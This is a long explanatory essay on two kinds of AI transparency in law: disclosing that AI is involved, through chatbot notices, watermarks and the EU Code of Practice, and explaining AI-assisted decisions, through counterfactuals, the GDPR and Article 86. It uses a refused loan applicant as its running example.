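# Disclosing AI Involvement and Explaining AI Decisions: Two Kinds of Transparency in Law

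## Two meanings of transparency in AI law

In artificial intelligence (AI) law, "transparency" covers two duties. One is to tell people that AI is involved, for example that they are talking to a chatbot, that software generated a picture, or that a system took part in a decision about them. The other is to tell people the reasons for a decision that AI helped make. Lawmakers sometimes use the word for both duties in the same sentence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both, and its rules on chatbots and AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). China and California also have labelling rules.

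A loan refusal illustrates the difference. A woman of 32 who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account applies to her bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a scoring system, software that a specialist firm trained on past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Her score falls below the cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan and tells her through a chatbot it bought from a different firm. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to study how lenders can explain such refusals.

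### Four things the applicant could learn

| What she could learn | Question it answers | Who must tell | Who receives it | What the teller must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is dealing with a chatbot | Is this a person or a machine? | The chatbot's maker | Everyone who chats with it | That the product is a chatbot |
| AI took part in the decision | Did a machine have a hand in this? | The bank | Every applicant it scored | That her application went through the system |
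| How the scoring system works in general | What does it look at, and how much does each thing count? | The system's maker to the bank, and the bank to customers | The bank's staff, then applicants | The system's data, logic and limits |
| Why the bank refused her | Why me, and what would have changed the answer? | The bank | This applicant | The system, her data, and what the bank did with her score |

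The AI Act classes the companies in the third column as providers or deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The two software firms are therefore providers, and the bank is the deployer in both cases. If the bank had built its own scoring system, it would be both provider and deployer.

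The chatbot notice requires the least work. The duty falls on the provider and does not apply where it is obvious to the person that they are dealing with AI, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The provider can write the sentence once, before the woman has applied for anything, and it will be true for every customer of every bank that buys the product.

Disclosure of AI involvement works in much the same way for pictures, sound and text. A visible label is a sign that people can see or hear, such as an icon or a caption, indicating that AI generated or modified the content. A machine-readable mark is a hidden signal that software can detect, such as a watermark or signed metadata (a note inside the file whose signature reveals tampering). William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* (2026), another law firm's briefing, distinguishes marking content from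 labelling deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). If the bank had sent the woman a video of an AI-generated adviser, the caption would have been for her and the watermark for the software of whatever platform carried the video, but neither would have given her any information about the loan.

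The scoring system falls under heavier rules because it is a high-risk AI system. The Act uses that term for systems in certain listed areas, such as hiring, policing and credit, and for the safety parts of regulated products. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* contains the list, which includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, counts the scoring of consumer loans as high-risk. It excludes customer support and complaint handling around the credit decision, because those systems do not assess anybody's creditworthiness. The woman therefore deals with two AI systems in one conversation, and the one she can see is subject to the lighter rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or 2026 Omnibus, an amending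 law of July 2026, has postponed the high-risk rules.

Only the bank is well placed to tell the applicant that AI took part in the decision, since the scoring firm may not know who has applied. The bank can still give every applicant the same one-sentence notice. A company breaks the Act if it doesn't tell people that it used a high-risk system on them. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says applicants should be able to spot this failure and complain about it.

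The third row of the table moves from disclosure to explanation. A general account of how the system works explains the system but not her refusal. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses the usual term, global explanation, and gives the example of the weight that a system puts on yearly income across all its cases. This knowledge starts with the provider, who under *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act should design a high-risk system so that deployers can understand how it works. How hard that is depends on the model. Someone with training can read the formula of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that lenders have long used. A large neural network has no such readable formula, so the bank needs a second method to describe what the network does.

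To explain why it refused this woman, the bank needs a local explanation, one that applies to a single case. The scoring system is a function f that turns an applicant's data x into a score, and the bank lends when f(x) ≥ t, where t is the cut-off. The woman's data are x₀ = (age 32, income $50,000, balance $4,000), and f(x₀) < t. The bank could give her a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the decision. To find one, it searches for a point x_C close to x₀ at which f(x_C) ≥ t. If it finds one with the same age and income and a balance of $14,000, it can tell her that her balance was too low and that she should raise it to $14,000 before she applies again.

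To get this far, the bank needs the data that went into her score, the cut-off, and the ability to run the system on invented applicants. To give her reliable advice, it also needs to know whether she would still pass if her other circumstances changed. Suppose she moves to a job that pays $55,000 and saves $5,000 a year. She reaches $14,000 after two years, but by then she is 34 and has a different income, so x_C no longer describes her. The advice still holds if f gives a passing score to everyone in some region around x_C that includes her new position. Günther and colleagues express this condition as two bounds, l < x_C < u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them. Telling her only that she needs $14,000 doesn't give her those bounds.

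A counterfactual is only one form of explanation. Górski also describes explanations that give each input a share in the result (for example, that an applicant's age contributed 40% to the rejection) and explanations that name a step the person can take, such as cancelling a credit card, rather than something they cannot change, such as their age. The score may not be the whole reason for the decision, because somebody at the bank chose the cut-off and a loan officer may have looked at the file. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, which sets out the AI Act's right to explanation, the deployer must explain both the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

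European data-protection law already gives some guidance on how much detail an applicant can expect. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, an algorithm rated a woman financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other defences. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that she had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this right does not cover the algorithm itself, and a formula that the person cannot use does not satisfy it.

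Disclosing AI involvement requires one fact, about where something came from or what somebody used. Explaining a decision requires knowledge of the system and, to answer this woman's question, of her case as well. Anyone with access to the bank's files can check whether a notice that AI took part is true. An explanation, however, can sound plausible and still misdescribe what produced the result. Checking whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the result, takes much the same knowledge as writing it did. The border between the two duties is not perfectly sharp. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's "role", which involves more than saying whether AI was used but less than giving the reasons for the decision.

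### Both duties in one article

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires both disclosure and explanation. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it assessed her by automated processing of data, it must also tell her that, without being asked, along with her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. She can then request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, give her own view and ask for a review. Both duties extend beyond AI, since "automated processing" would presumably cover a simple points table in a spreadsheet.

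Article 13 of the same directive requires only disclosure. In the text published by the Council of the EU, it obliges lenders to tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their data, but not to explain why they received that particular offer.

Commentators disagree about whether the woman could also rely on the AI Act. Górski thinks she could not, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere, and the credit directive does. Günther and colleagues assume that a loan applicant can use Article 86 in some circumstances. The wording supports Górski on the main point, but "to the extent" may still let the woman rely on Article 86 for any part of the right that the directive does not provide.

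### Records and access for authorities

A bank may also have to account for its decisions to someone other than the customer. Article 18 of the European Union's credit directive requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used to assess each applicant. A regulator, court or auditor can use these records, which the applicant need never see, to check for patterns that no single refusal can reveal, such as whether the system turns down women more often than men with the same finances. The records are of little use unless the authority also has the power to open them and, where necessary, test the system.

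*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows that access can matter to an individual as well. A company cannot refuse all explanation by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives, so the authority or court may see more than the person does.

Explanations also depend on records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an explanation as a decision's stored record "read back to the person it affected". If the bank has not kept the data and the version of the system that produced the woman's score, it will struggle to give her a faithful explanation a year later. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act's requirements into a list of practical checks. They started from general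 ethical principles, including transparency, but found that these only partly covered the Act's governance duties. They therefore added four categories, two of which are record keeping and technical documentation.

### One word in the official texts

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act covers both meanings of transparency. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that set out a law's purpose but create no duties themselves. This one repeats seven ethical principles, including transparency, that an expert group appointed by the European Commission drew up in 2019. It defines transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", makes people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and informs deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations and affected people of their rights. In the loan example, this definition covers the stored files,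 the reasons for the refusal, the chatbot notice, the scoring firm's instructions to the bank and the notice that the woman may contest the result.

However, the definition treats making people aware as something that somebody has to do, and explainability as a property that the system should have. A bank could run a perfectly explainable scoring system, never explain a refusal to anyone, and still fit the definition. The expert group's guidelines, as summarised by PANELFIT, a European research project on data ethics and law, divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. They extend explainability to the human decisions around a system as well as to its technical workings.

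The other text that lawmakers often turn to comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it last revised in 2024, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It does not bind governments legally, but those that adhere to it make a political commitment. Its principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", calls on the organisations that develop and use AI to provide four kinds of information:

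1. information that fosters a general understanding of AI systems, including what they can and cannot do;
2. information that makes people aware of their interactions with AI, including at work;
3. plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it;
4. information that enables people whom an output harms to challenge it.

All four must suit the context, but only the information about the logic behind an output carries the extra condition "where feasible and useful".

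The commentary in OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* says that the term transparency "carries multiple meanings". The first it gives is disclosure, which includes telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or that AI took part in a decision. It defines explainability separately, as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The commentary says that disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction, and that it may become less useful or practicable as AI becomes more widespread. Explainability may reduce accuracy, because a system simple enough for people to understand may predict less well, and it may burden small firms most.

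Recital 27 treats traceability as part of transparency, whereas the OECD moved its passage on traceability to the accountability principle in its 2024 revision. Under the revised text, organisations should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries.

Lawyers, researchers and campaigners disagree about which of these duties matters most. Some think people need above all to know that AI is involved, since otherwise they have no reason to ask anything further. Others put explanations first, because a person can hardly contest a decision she does not understand. Still others think both matter less than good records and authorities with the power to inspect them.

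## The case for telling people that AI is involved

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law to stop people from mistaking machines for humans. He named it after Alan Turing, whose test checks whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation, and after a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Under the proposal, designers should make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. Walsh argues that someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car would want the other side to disclose whether it is the dealer or the dealer's own bot.

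Most of Walsh's reasons concern harm. A machine could impersonate someone its victim trusts. People could have accidents because they credit a system with human abilities it lacks, or they could grow attached to it. Drivers who know that the car ahead is autonomous can better predict what it will do, such as stop at the lights. Online poker players want to know whether they are playing against bots because bots never tire and calculate odds very accurately. When Walsh asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status.

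He concedes that some deception might be useful, since a robot that passes for human might make a better companion for an elderly person. He also concedes that the red flag law restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways, before Parliament dropped it in 1896. But he thinks the public had a right to a warning until society had adjusted, and he accepts that lawmakers might one day repeal his own law once AI systems are normal. Part of his argument is therefore temporary, but his point about fairness would still apply, because a bot at a poker table keeps its advantages even when the other players are used to bots.

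The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a harsher law. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, long extracts from which appear in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and argued for a ban on both making and distributing them. Democracy, he argued, depends on the informed consent of citizens. Anyone who can send them convincing fake people, tuned to their fears and anxieties, can control their attention and lead them either to accept policies that leave them easier to manipulate or to stop paying attention altogether. He thought that teaching people to spot the fakes would not be enough, because the damage to trust would still be enormous. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the comparison with counterfeit money supports this argument less than it seems to. Forged notes erode trust in a currency, whereas Dennett's worry about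 counterfeit people is mainly a loss of freedom, and he shifts from one to the other.

Walsh and Dennett argue mostly from consequences. Others treat deception as a wrong in itself, so they would say that a company that lets a customer believe she is confiding in a person wrongs her even if the advice is good and she loses nothing. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. She also argued from consequences, saying that transparency protects trust. Whether the argument rests on consequences or on a right affects what evidence could count against a duty to disclose. An experiment in which notices change nobody's behaviour weakens the case for notices meant to prevent harm, but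 it matters much less if they are meant to respect a right.

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), drafted by the chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's code, aims to make it easier for people to identify deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. It argues that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from human work, and that this opens the way to large-scale fraud, impersonation and manipulation.

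Disclosure also looks practical, because nobody needs to understand how a model works to disclose its use. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (Harel and Marron, 2023) separates the question of whether a machine is intelligent from the everyday question "Am I interacting with a human or with a machine?", which it describes as seemingly simpler. Some of Dennett's critics conflated the two. He had long held that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and several Daily Nous readers objected that this left him little ground for calling a convincing machine a counterfeit. Other readers replied that whether a chatbot has beliefs and whether a company may pass it off as a human being are separate questions. The reply seems right, since the bank in the loan example can truthfully tell its customer that she is talking to software without taking any view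 on what goes on inside it.

Disclosure also costs little, at least for a notice like the chatbot's, which its maker writes only once. Marks inside content cost more, but a developer who builds a watermark into a model can supply the watermark to every company whose products run on that model.

### How marking works

A notice is enough when someone is conversing with an AI system. But pictures, recordings and text may be copied many times before someone sees them, and the notice can be lost. Developers therefore also embed marks in the content that software can detect.

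One method is signed metadata that records where a file came from. The best-known standard is that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For an AI-generated image it works roughly like this:

1. The system writes a short record stating which tool made the image, when, and that the tool was AI.
2. It runs the image through a hash function, which turns the data into a short string that would come out differently if a single pixel changed, and adds the string to the record.
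3. It signs the record with a private key that only the company holds, and attaches a certificate linking the matching public key to the company's name.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the record came from that company and nobody has altered the image since.

A valid signature is strong evidence of origin. A missing one is evidence of very little, because a screenshot leaves the record behind.

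A watermark can survive a screenshot because it sits in the content itself, in faint changes to pixels or sounds or, for text, in the choice of words. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a method for watermarking text. Before the language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose a green token. The lists change at every step, so a reader is unlikely to notice anything. A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

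Suppose a text has T tokens, G of them green, and that the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary. Somebody who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector measures how far the text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 150 English words, would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. If 130 are green, z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2, a score that unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 tries. A single sentence of 20 tokens with 13 green has the same 65% green share, but z = 3/√5 ≈ 1.3, and about one unmarked sentence in eight has at least 13 green tokens by chance. A teacher who treated this as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse about one honest pupil in eight.

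At a green share of 65%, z equals 0.3√T, so a text needs about 178 tokens to reach a score of 4. Even a better detector of this kind could not identify the 20-token sentence, because it contains too little evidence. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text and the new tokens are green only half the time, the count falls to about 115 and z to 2.1, a score that occurs by chance about one time in fifty. The real loss is larger, since each list depends on the token before it. A low score means only that the detector found no clear trace of this particular key, not that a person wrote the text.

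Image watermarks also have weaknesses. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transparency as Architecture* that ordinary compression, resizing and cropping can damage them. They add that when developers train a model on synthetic data, it may learn the watermark as if it were a feature of the subject. Watermarks are weaker still in models that anyone can download, because the watermarking key has to be distributed with the model, at least implicitly.

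Fingerprinting and logging leave the content untouched. The provider computes and stores a compact description of every image or recording it generates. This description barely changes when somebody crops or compresses the file. For text, the provider can store the output itself. To check a suspicious item, it looks for a match in its records. The content contains no mark that someone could strip out, but the provider has to keep a record of what its users made, which is expensive and bad for their privacy.

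Dennett modelled his proposal on the EURion constellation, the pattern of small rings on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. But central banks put that pattern on genuine notes, while an AI mark has to go on the imitation, and the people most intent on deceiving have the least reason to leave it there. Dennett also wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks. These might deter companies but would be hard to enforce against someone running a downloaded model at home.

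### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has turned these techniques into detailed commitments in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties to mark and label content. The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026, and signing is voluntary. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, but authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when setting fines.

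Providers who sign must normally mark content with at least digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. If it is shorter than 200 tokens, it needs no mark, because current techniques do not reach a basic level of reliability on such short texts. Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone. Software that tries to recognise AI content without relying on a mark is also optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

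Signatories must also offer a detection tool for every kind of mark they use, and generally let the public use it for free. They may, however, restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can mislead. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check a paragraph of text. There is also no fixed limit on errors. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, but they use their own benchmarks until common ones exist, so the claim that origin is easy to check rests largely on their own testing for now.

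With many separate detectors, a person checking a suspicious picture would have to try Google's, then OpenAI's, then everyone else's. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, through a common access method, a readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable.

Companies that publish deepfakes, or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, must attach a visible label featuring the letters "AI". People must be able to recognise it at once, without clicking on anything. On a video, the label appears at the start and again after advertising breaks, and an audio deepfake normally opens with a spoken disclaimer. The EU supplies three free icons: one reading "AI generated", one reading "AI modified", and a plain one to which companies can add their own text or clickable details. Companies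 may use an equivalent design instead.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the part on marking and 192 for the part on labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the marking part. xAI, which develops Grok, and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list.

The drafters relaxed several requirements between December 2025 and June 2026, as the law firm Freshfields describes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

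| Matter | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, with no number given | At least two, with exceptions |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where the other marks fall short | Optional |
| Text | Signed certificate of origin available to users | Watermark from 200 tokens |
| Categories of content | Deployers must classify it as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" | No compulsory classification, but separate optional icons |

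In the spring, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) proposed requiring providers to add a second, publicly readable watermark to images, audio and video, so that anyone could find the right detector even after the metadata was lost. In the final Code, this watermark is only one of four ways to make detectors work together. The change gives providers more freedom but makes checking somewhat harder for the public, at least until 2027.

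### How much AI is enough?

Whether AI produced something is a yes-or-no question for a chatbot or an image generated from a prompt, but not for a great deal of other content. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, gives the example of a video that may contain AI subtitles, automated filters, a corrected voice, an edited background, enhanced lighting or entirely generated people. She argues that the relevant question is whether AI materially changed what the video communicates, not just whether someone used AI. Schmitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion about fact-checking. When editors and a language model take turns revising a text, they argue, the marks degrade until nobody can cleanly separate the human contribution from the machine's.

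The first draft's two categories were meant to deal with this. "AI-assisted" included removing an object from a photograph, summarising a human-written text, and using beauty filters that alter a person's apparent age. It even included noise removal, if the result made an interview seem to have taken place somewhere else. Compulsory classification was hard to keep because the same tool can clean up a recording or change its meaning, and deployers would have had to decide each time which it had done.

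The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties, final since July 2026, set the limits of those duties case by case. According to Reed Smith's summary, providers need not mark translations, source code or short outputs. A film with AI-generated backgrounds probably needs no deepfake label, but one with AI-generated or digitally de-aged actors does. An advertiser may show a real product against an AI background without a label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Spellchecking and colour correction generally fall outside the rules. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, still expects legal uncertainty to last until authorities begin to enforce the rules.

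Most of these distinctions are sensible, but they depend on whether the result would mislead a viewer rather than on its origin, and honest people can disagree about what is misleading. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that disclosure is a simple factual matter, though more for visible labels than for machine-readable marks. A mark can record that a particular system removed an object at a particular time, as the Code encourages, without anyone deciding whether the removal was important.

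Published text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Signatories have to describe their arrangements for review but do not have to record that anyone reviewed a given article. A reader who suspects that nobody reviewed it has no record to check, and an authority would need evidence from inside the newsroom.

Walsh foresaw some of this in 2015. He thought readers might accept computer-generated stock price tables and weather maps without a label but want one on match reports, and he was unsure about piano music in the style of Chopin. He concluded that there is a line to draw somewhere, even if nobody yet knows where. That is a fair reply to anyone who would abolish labels because of the borderline cases, but it does not help an editor decide one of them.

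### Origin is not truth

Even an accurate label gives limited information. Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which state how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead or hurt people. A purely process-based rule would require a label on an accurate AI-generated map but not on a genuine photograph of an old flood posted as this morning's news. Dennett's comparison with money fails here because its origin makes a forged banknote worthless, while an AI-written weather report can still be correct.

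The Code's drafters accept the limit. Their label is meant to inform people about artificial origin and is "not aimed at" telling them whether the content is trustworthy. There is a good reason for this: a company that labels only origin can let readers judge what is misleading, whereas a harm-based label would require it to make that judgment itself, often in the middle of a political dispute and across enormous numbers of posts.

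EU law also bases disclosure partly on a judgement about deception. Machine-readable marks depend on how a system produced the content, while the visible label on a deepfake also depends on whether the content would falsely appear authentic. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) saw a similar mixture in the icon in the Code's second draft, which it placed in an "uncomfortable middle ground" between a neutral symbol that gives access to information about provenance and a category label that tells people what to infer. It urged the chairs to keep the icon interactive and give people more context. The final Code only recommends the interactive layer, which a task force is to develop further. Without that layer, viewers learn that AI altered a video but not whether it changed the lighting or the speaker's words.

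People can also deceive in the opposite way, by dismissing a genuine recording of themselves as AI-generated. Sekwenz notes that such claims may become a strategy of denial in politics. Labels on fakes do little to counter this, because a missing label doesn't prove that a recording is genuine. A camera that signed its recordings at the moment of capture, which the C2PA standard allows, would provide evidence of authenticity, but the AI Act's marking duty covers only content that AI systems generate or manipulate.

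## The case for giving people reasons

The main argument for a duty to explain is that a person who learns only that AI took part in a decision about her does not know whether the system had the right data on her, whether she has grounds for an appeal, or what she should change before she applies again. She can object to the use of AI, but she has little basis for challenging the decision itself.

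In 2009 Washington, DC, introduced IMPACT, a model that scored schoolteachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. The teachers knew about the model, but it was complex and proprietary, and those who were fired could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had colleagues among them, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022), uses her question to introduce a moral right to explanation, which would apply to human bureaucracies as well as to algorithms.

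### What one refused applicant could learn

A bank with a very simple scoring system shows what reasons add. The system uses an applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, her credit use (the percentage of her credit limit that she has already borrowed) and the number of payments she has missed:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 1.5 × credit use − 40 × missed payments

The pass mark is 500. One applicant earns €40,000, uses 60% of her limit and has missed one payment. She scores 500 + 80 − 90 − 40 = 450, so the bank refuses her.

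If the bank only has to disclose its use of AI, she receives a sentence such as "We used an automated system to assess your application." An applicant who scored 499 and one who passed would receive the same sentence. She might use it to ask for a human to review her file, but she would have nothing to point out to that person.

The bank could instead compare her with its average applicant and show how many points each factor cost her.

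| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 60% | 30% | −45 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −40 |
| Income | €40,000 | €50,000 | −20 |
| Score | 450 | 555 | −105 |

She can use this table to look for mistakes. Perhaps she paid on time and the bank recorded the payment wrongly. Correcting the record would raise her score to 490, still too low for approval, but she would then only need to cut her credit use to 53%. If she missed the payment because she was in hospital, she can ask a loan officer to take that into account.

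A counterfactual explanation is more useful for advice on what to do next. She needs 50 more points and cannot undo a missed payment, so she can change only her income or her credit use. She would pass with an income of €65,000, or with credit use of 26%, which gives 501 points. A program that compared the raw numbers would recommend the higher income, because 25 (thousand euros) is smaller than 34 (percentage points). Software therefore often divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that factor. If incomes typically differ by €15,000 and credit use by 25 percentage points, the rise in income counts as 25/15 ≈ 1.7 and the cut in credit use as 34/25 ≈ 1.4, so the program recommends the cut.

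Even with a formula this simple, the bank has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. If it compared her with someone who earns €60,000, uses 50% of their limit and has missed no payments, her income would lower her score by 40 points, the missed payment by 40 and her credit use by only 15. Credit use would go from the most important factor to the least important, yet both tables would be accurate. The bank can choose sensibly only if it knows what the applicant needs the explanation for.

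### What people need reasons for

The law professor Margot Kaminski argues in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that what people must be told depends on their other legal rights. Someone with a right to correct their data needs to see the errors in it, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the system used. Without that information, the other rights may be useless. The consumer organisation BEUC quotes this passage to support its view that a right to complain is ineffective without information on which to base a complaint.

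Vredenburgh offers a moral version of the argument, based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to present one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It involves having a say in what the rules are, getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected, and being able to plan. For example, someone who wants a loan in two years needs to know now what lenders reward.

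Vredenburgh borrows an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. A right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. She argues that informed self-advocacy is a weighty interest in institutions such as the criminal justice system, the welfare system or the credit market, where other people hold the power and knowledge of the rules is scattered among officials. People cannot realistically avoid these institutions the way they can avoid a restaurant whose unexplained rules they dislike.

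The second condition is harder to meet, because evidence of wrongdoing might protect people just as well as an explanation would, and is often cheaper. Kyle Behm, an American with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Although nobody had explained the rejections, the friend's tip was enough for Behm's father to file a discrimination complaint.

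But Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the test result might be evidence of anything. Similarly, a job applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are a doubtful one. She also needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant. This argument seems right for people who have no expert to help them, though it also shows how much expert help matters.

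An explanation detailed enough to be accurate may be too complicated to use, and one simple enough to use may mislead. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would avoid the problem but would be very expensive. Vredenburgh would instead require only high-level descriptions of the rules, together with free experts who can interpret them. Her example is Indiana, which automated decisions on who could receive welfare. Refusals gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. People had once been able to call their caseworker to ask which form or signature was missing, but a state senator said that now they "don't have anyone to call."

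A description of a system's rules can be enough for people to challenge its decisions. An Australian system for detecting benefit overpayments spread people's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. If a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the system would assume A$1,000 in every fortnight and could demand back benefits that the worker had rightly received while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without an explanation of their own case.

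Vredenburgh thinks people who want to plan are better served by general information about what causes good outcomes than by counterfactuals drawn from the model. The loan applicant could borrow from her sister for a week, bring her credit use down to 26% and qualify, without becoming any more likely to repay. Advice on what helps people repay would be harder to game, but less useful to her, since she wants to know what this bank will accept. A lender that refuses her by a formula has little ground to object if she asks about the formula.

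BEUC also argues that having to give reasons gives companies an incentive to avoid unfair or discriminatory criteria in the first place, even if individuals don't use the information well. This is plausible, but BEUC doesn't measure the effect, which would be weak if few people asked for reasons. Perhaps partly for this reason, BEUC wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Under its proposal, a company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline.

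### Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-developed version of this right, though people disputed for years whether it contained the right at all.

| Provision | When it applies | What it gives the person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When an organisation collects data from her | Notice of automated decision-making and "meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its likely consequences |
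| Article 14 | When it obtains her data elsewhere | The same |
| Article 15 | When she asks | The same, plus access to her data |
| Article 22 | When a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects on her | Protection from such decisions, with three exceptions, and safeguards where an exception applies |
| Recital 71 | Not binding by itself | A list of safeguards that includes "an explanation of the decision reached" |

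Articles 13, 14 and 15 therefore combine both kinds of transparency in one clause, because they require organisations to tell a person that automated decision-making exists and something about its logic. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The binding text of Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

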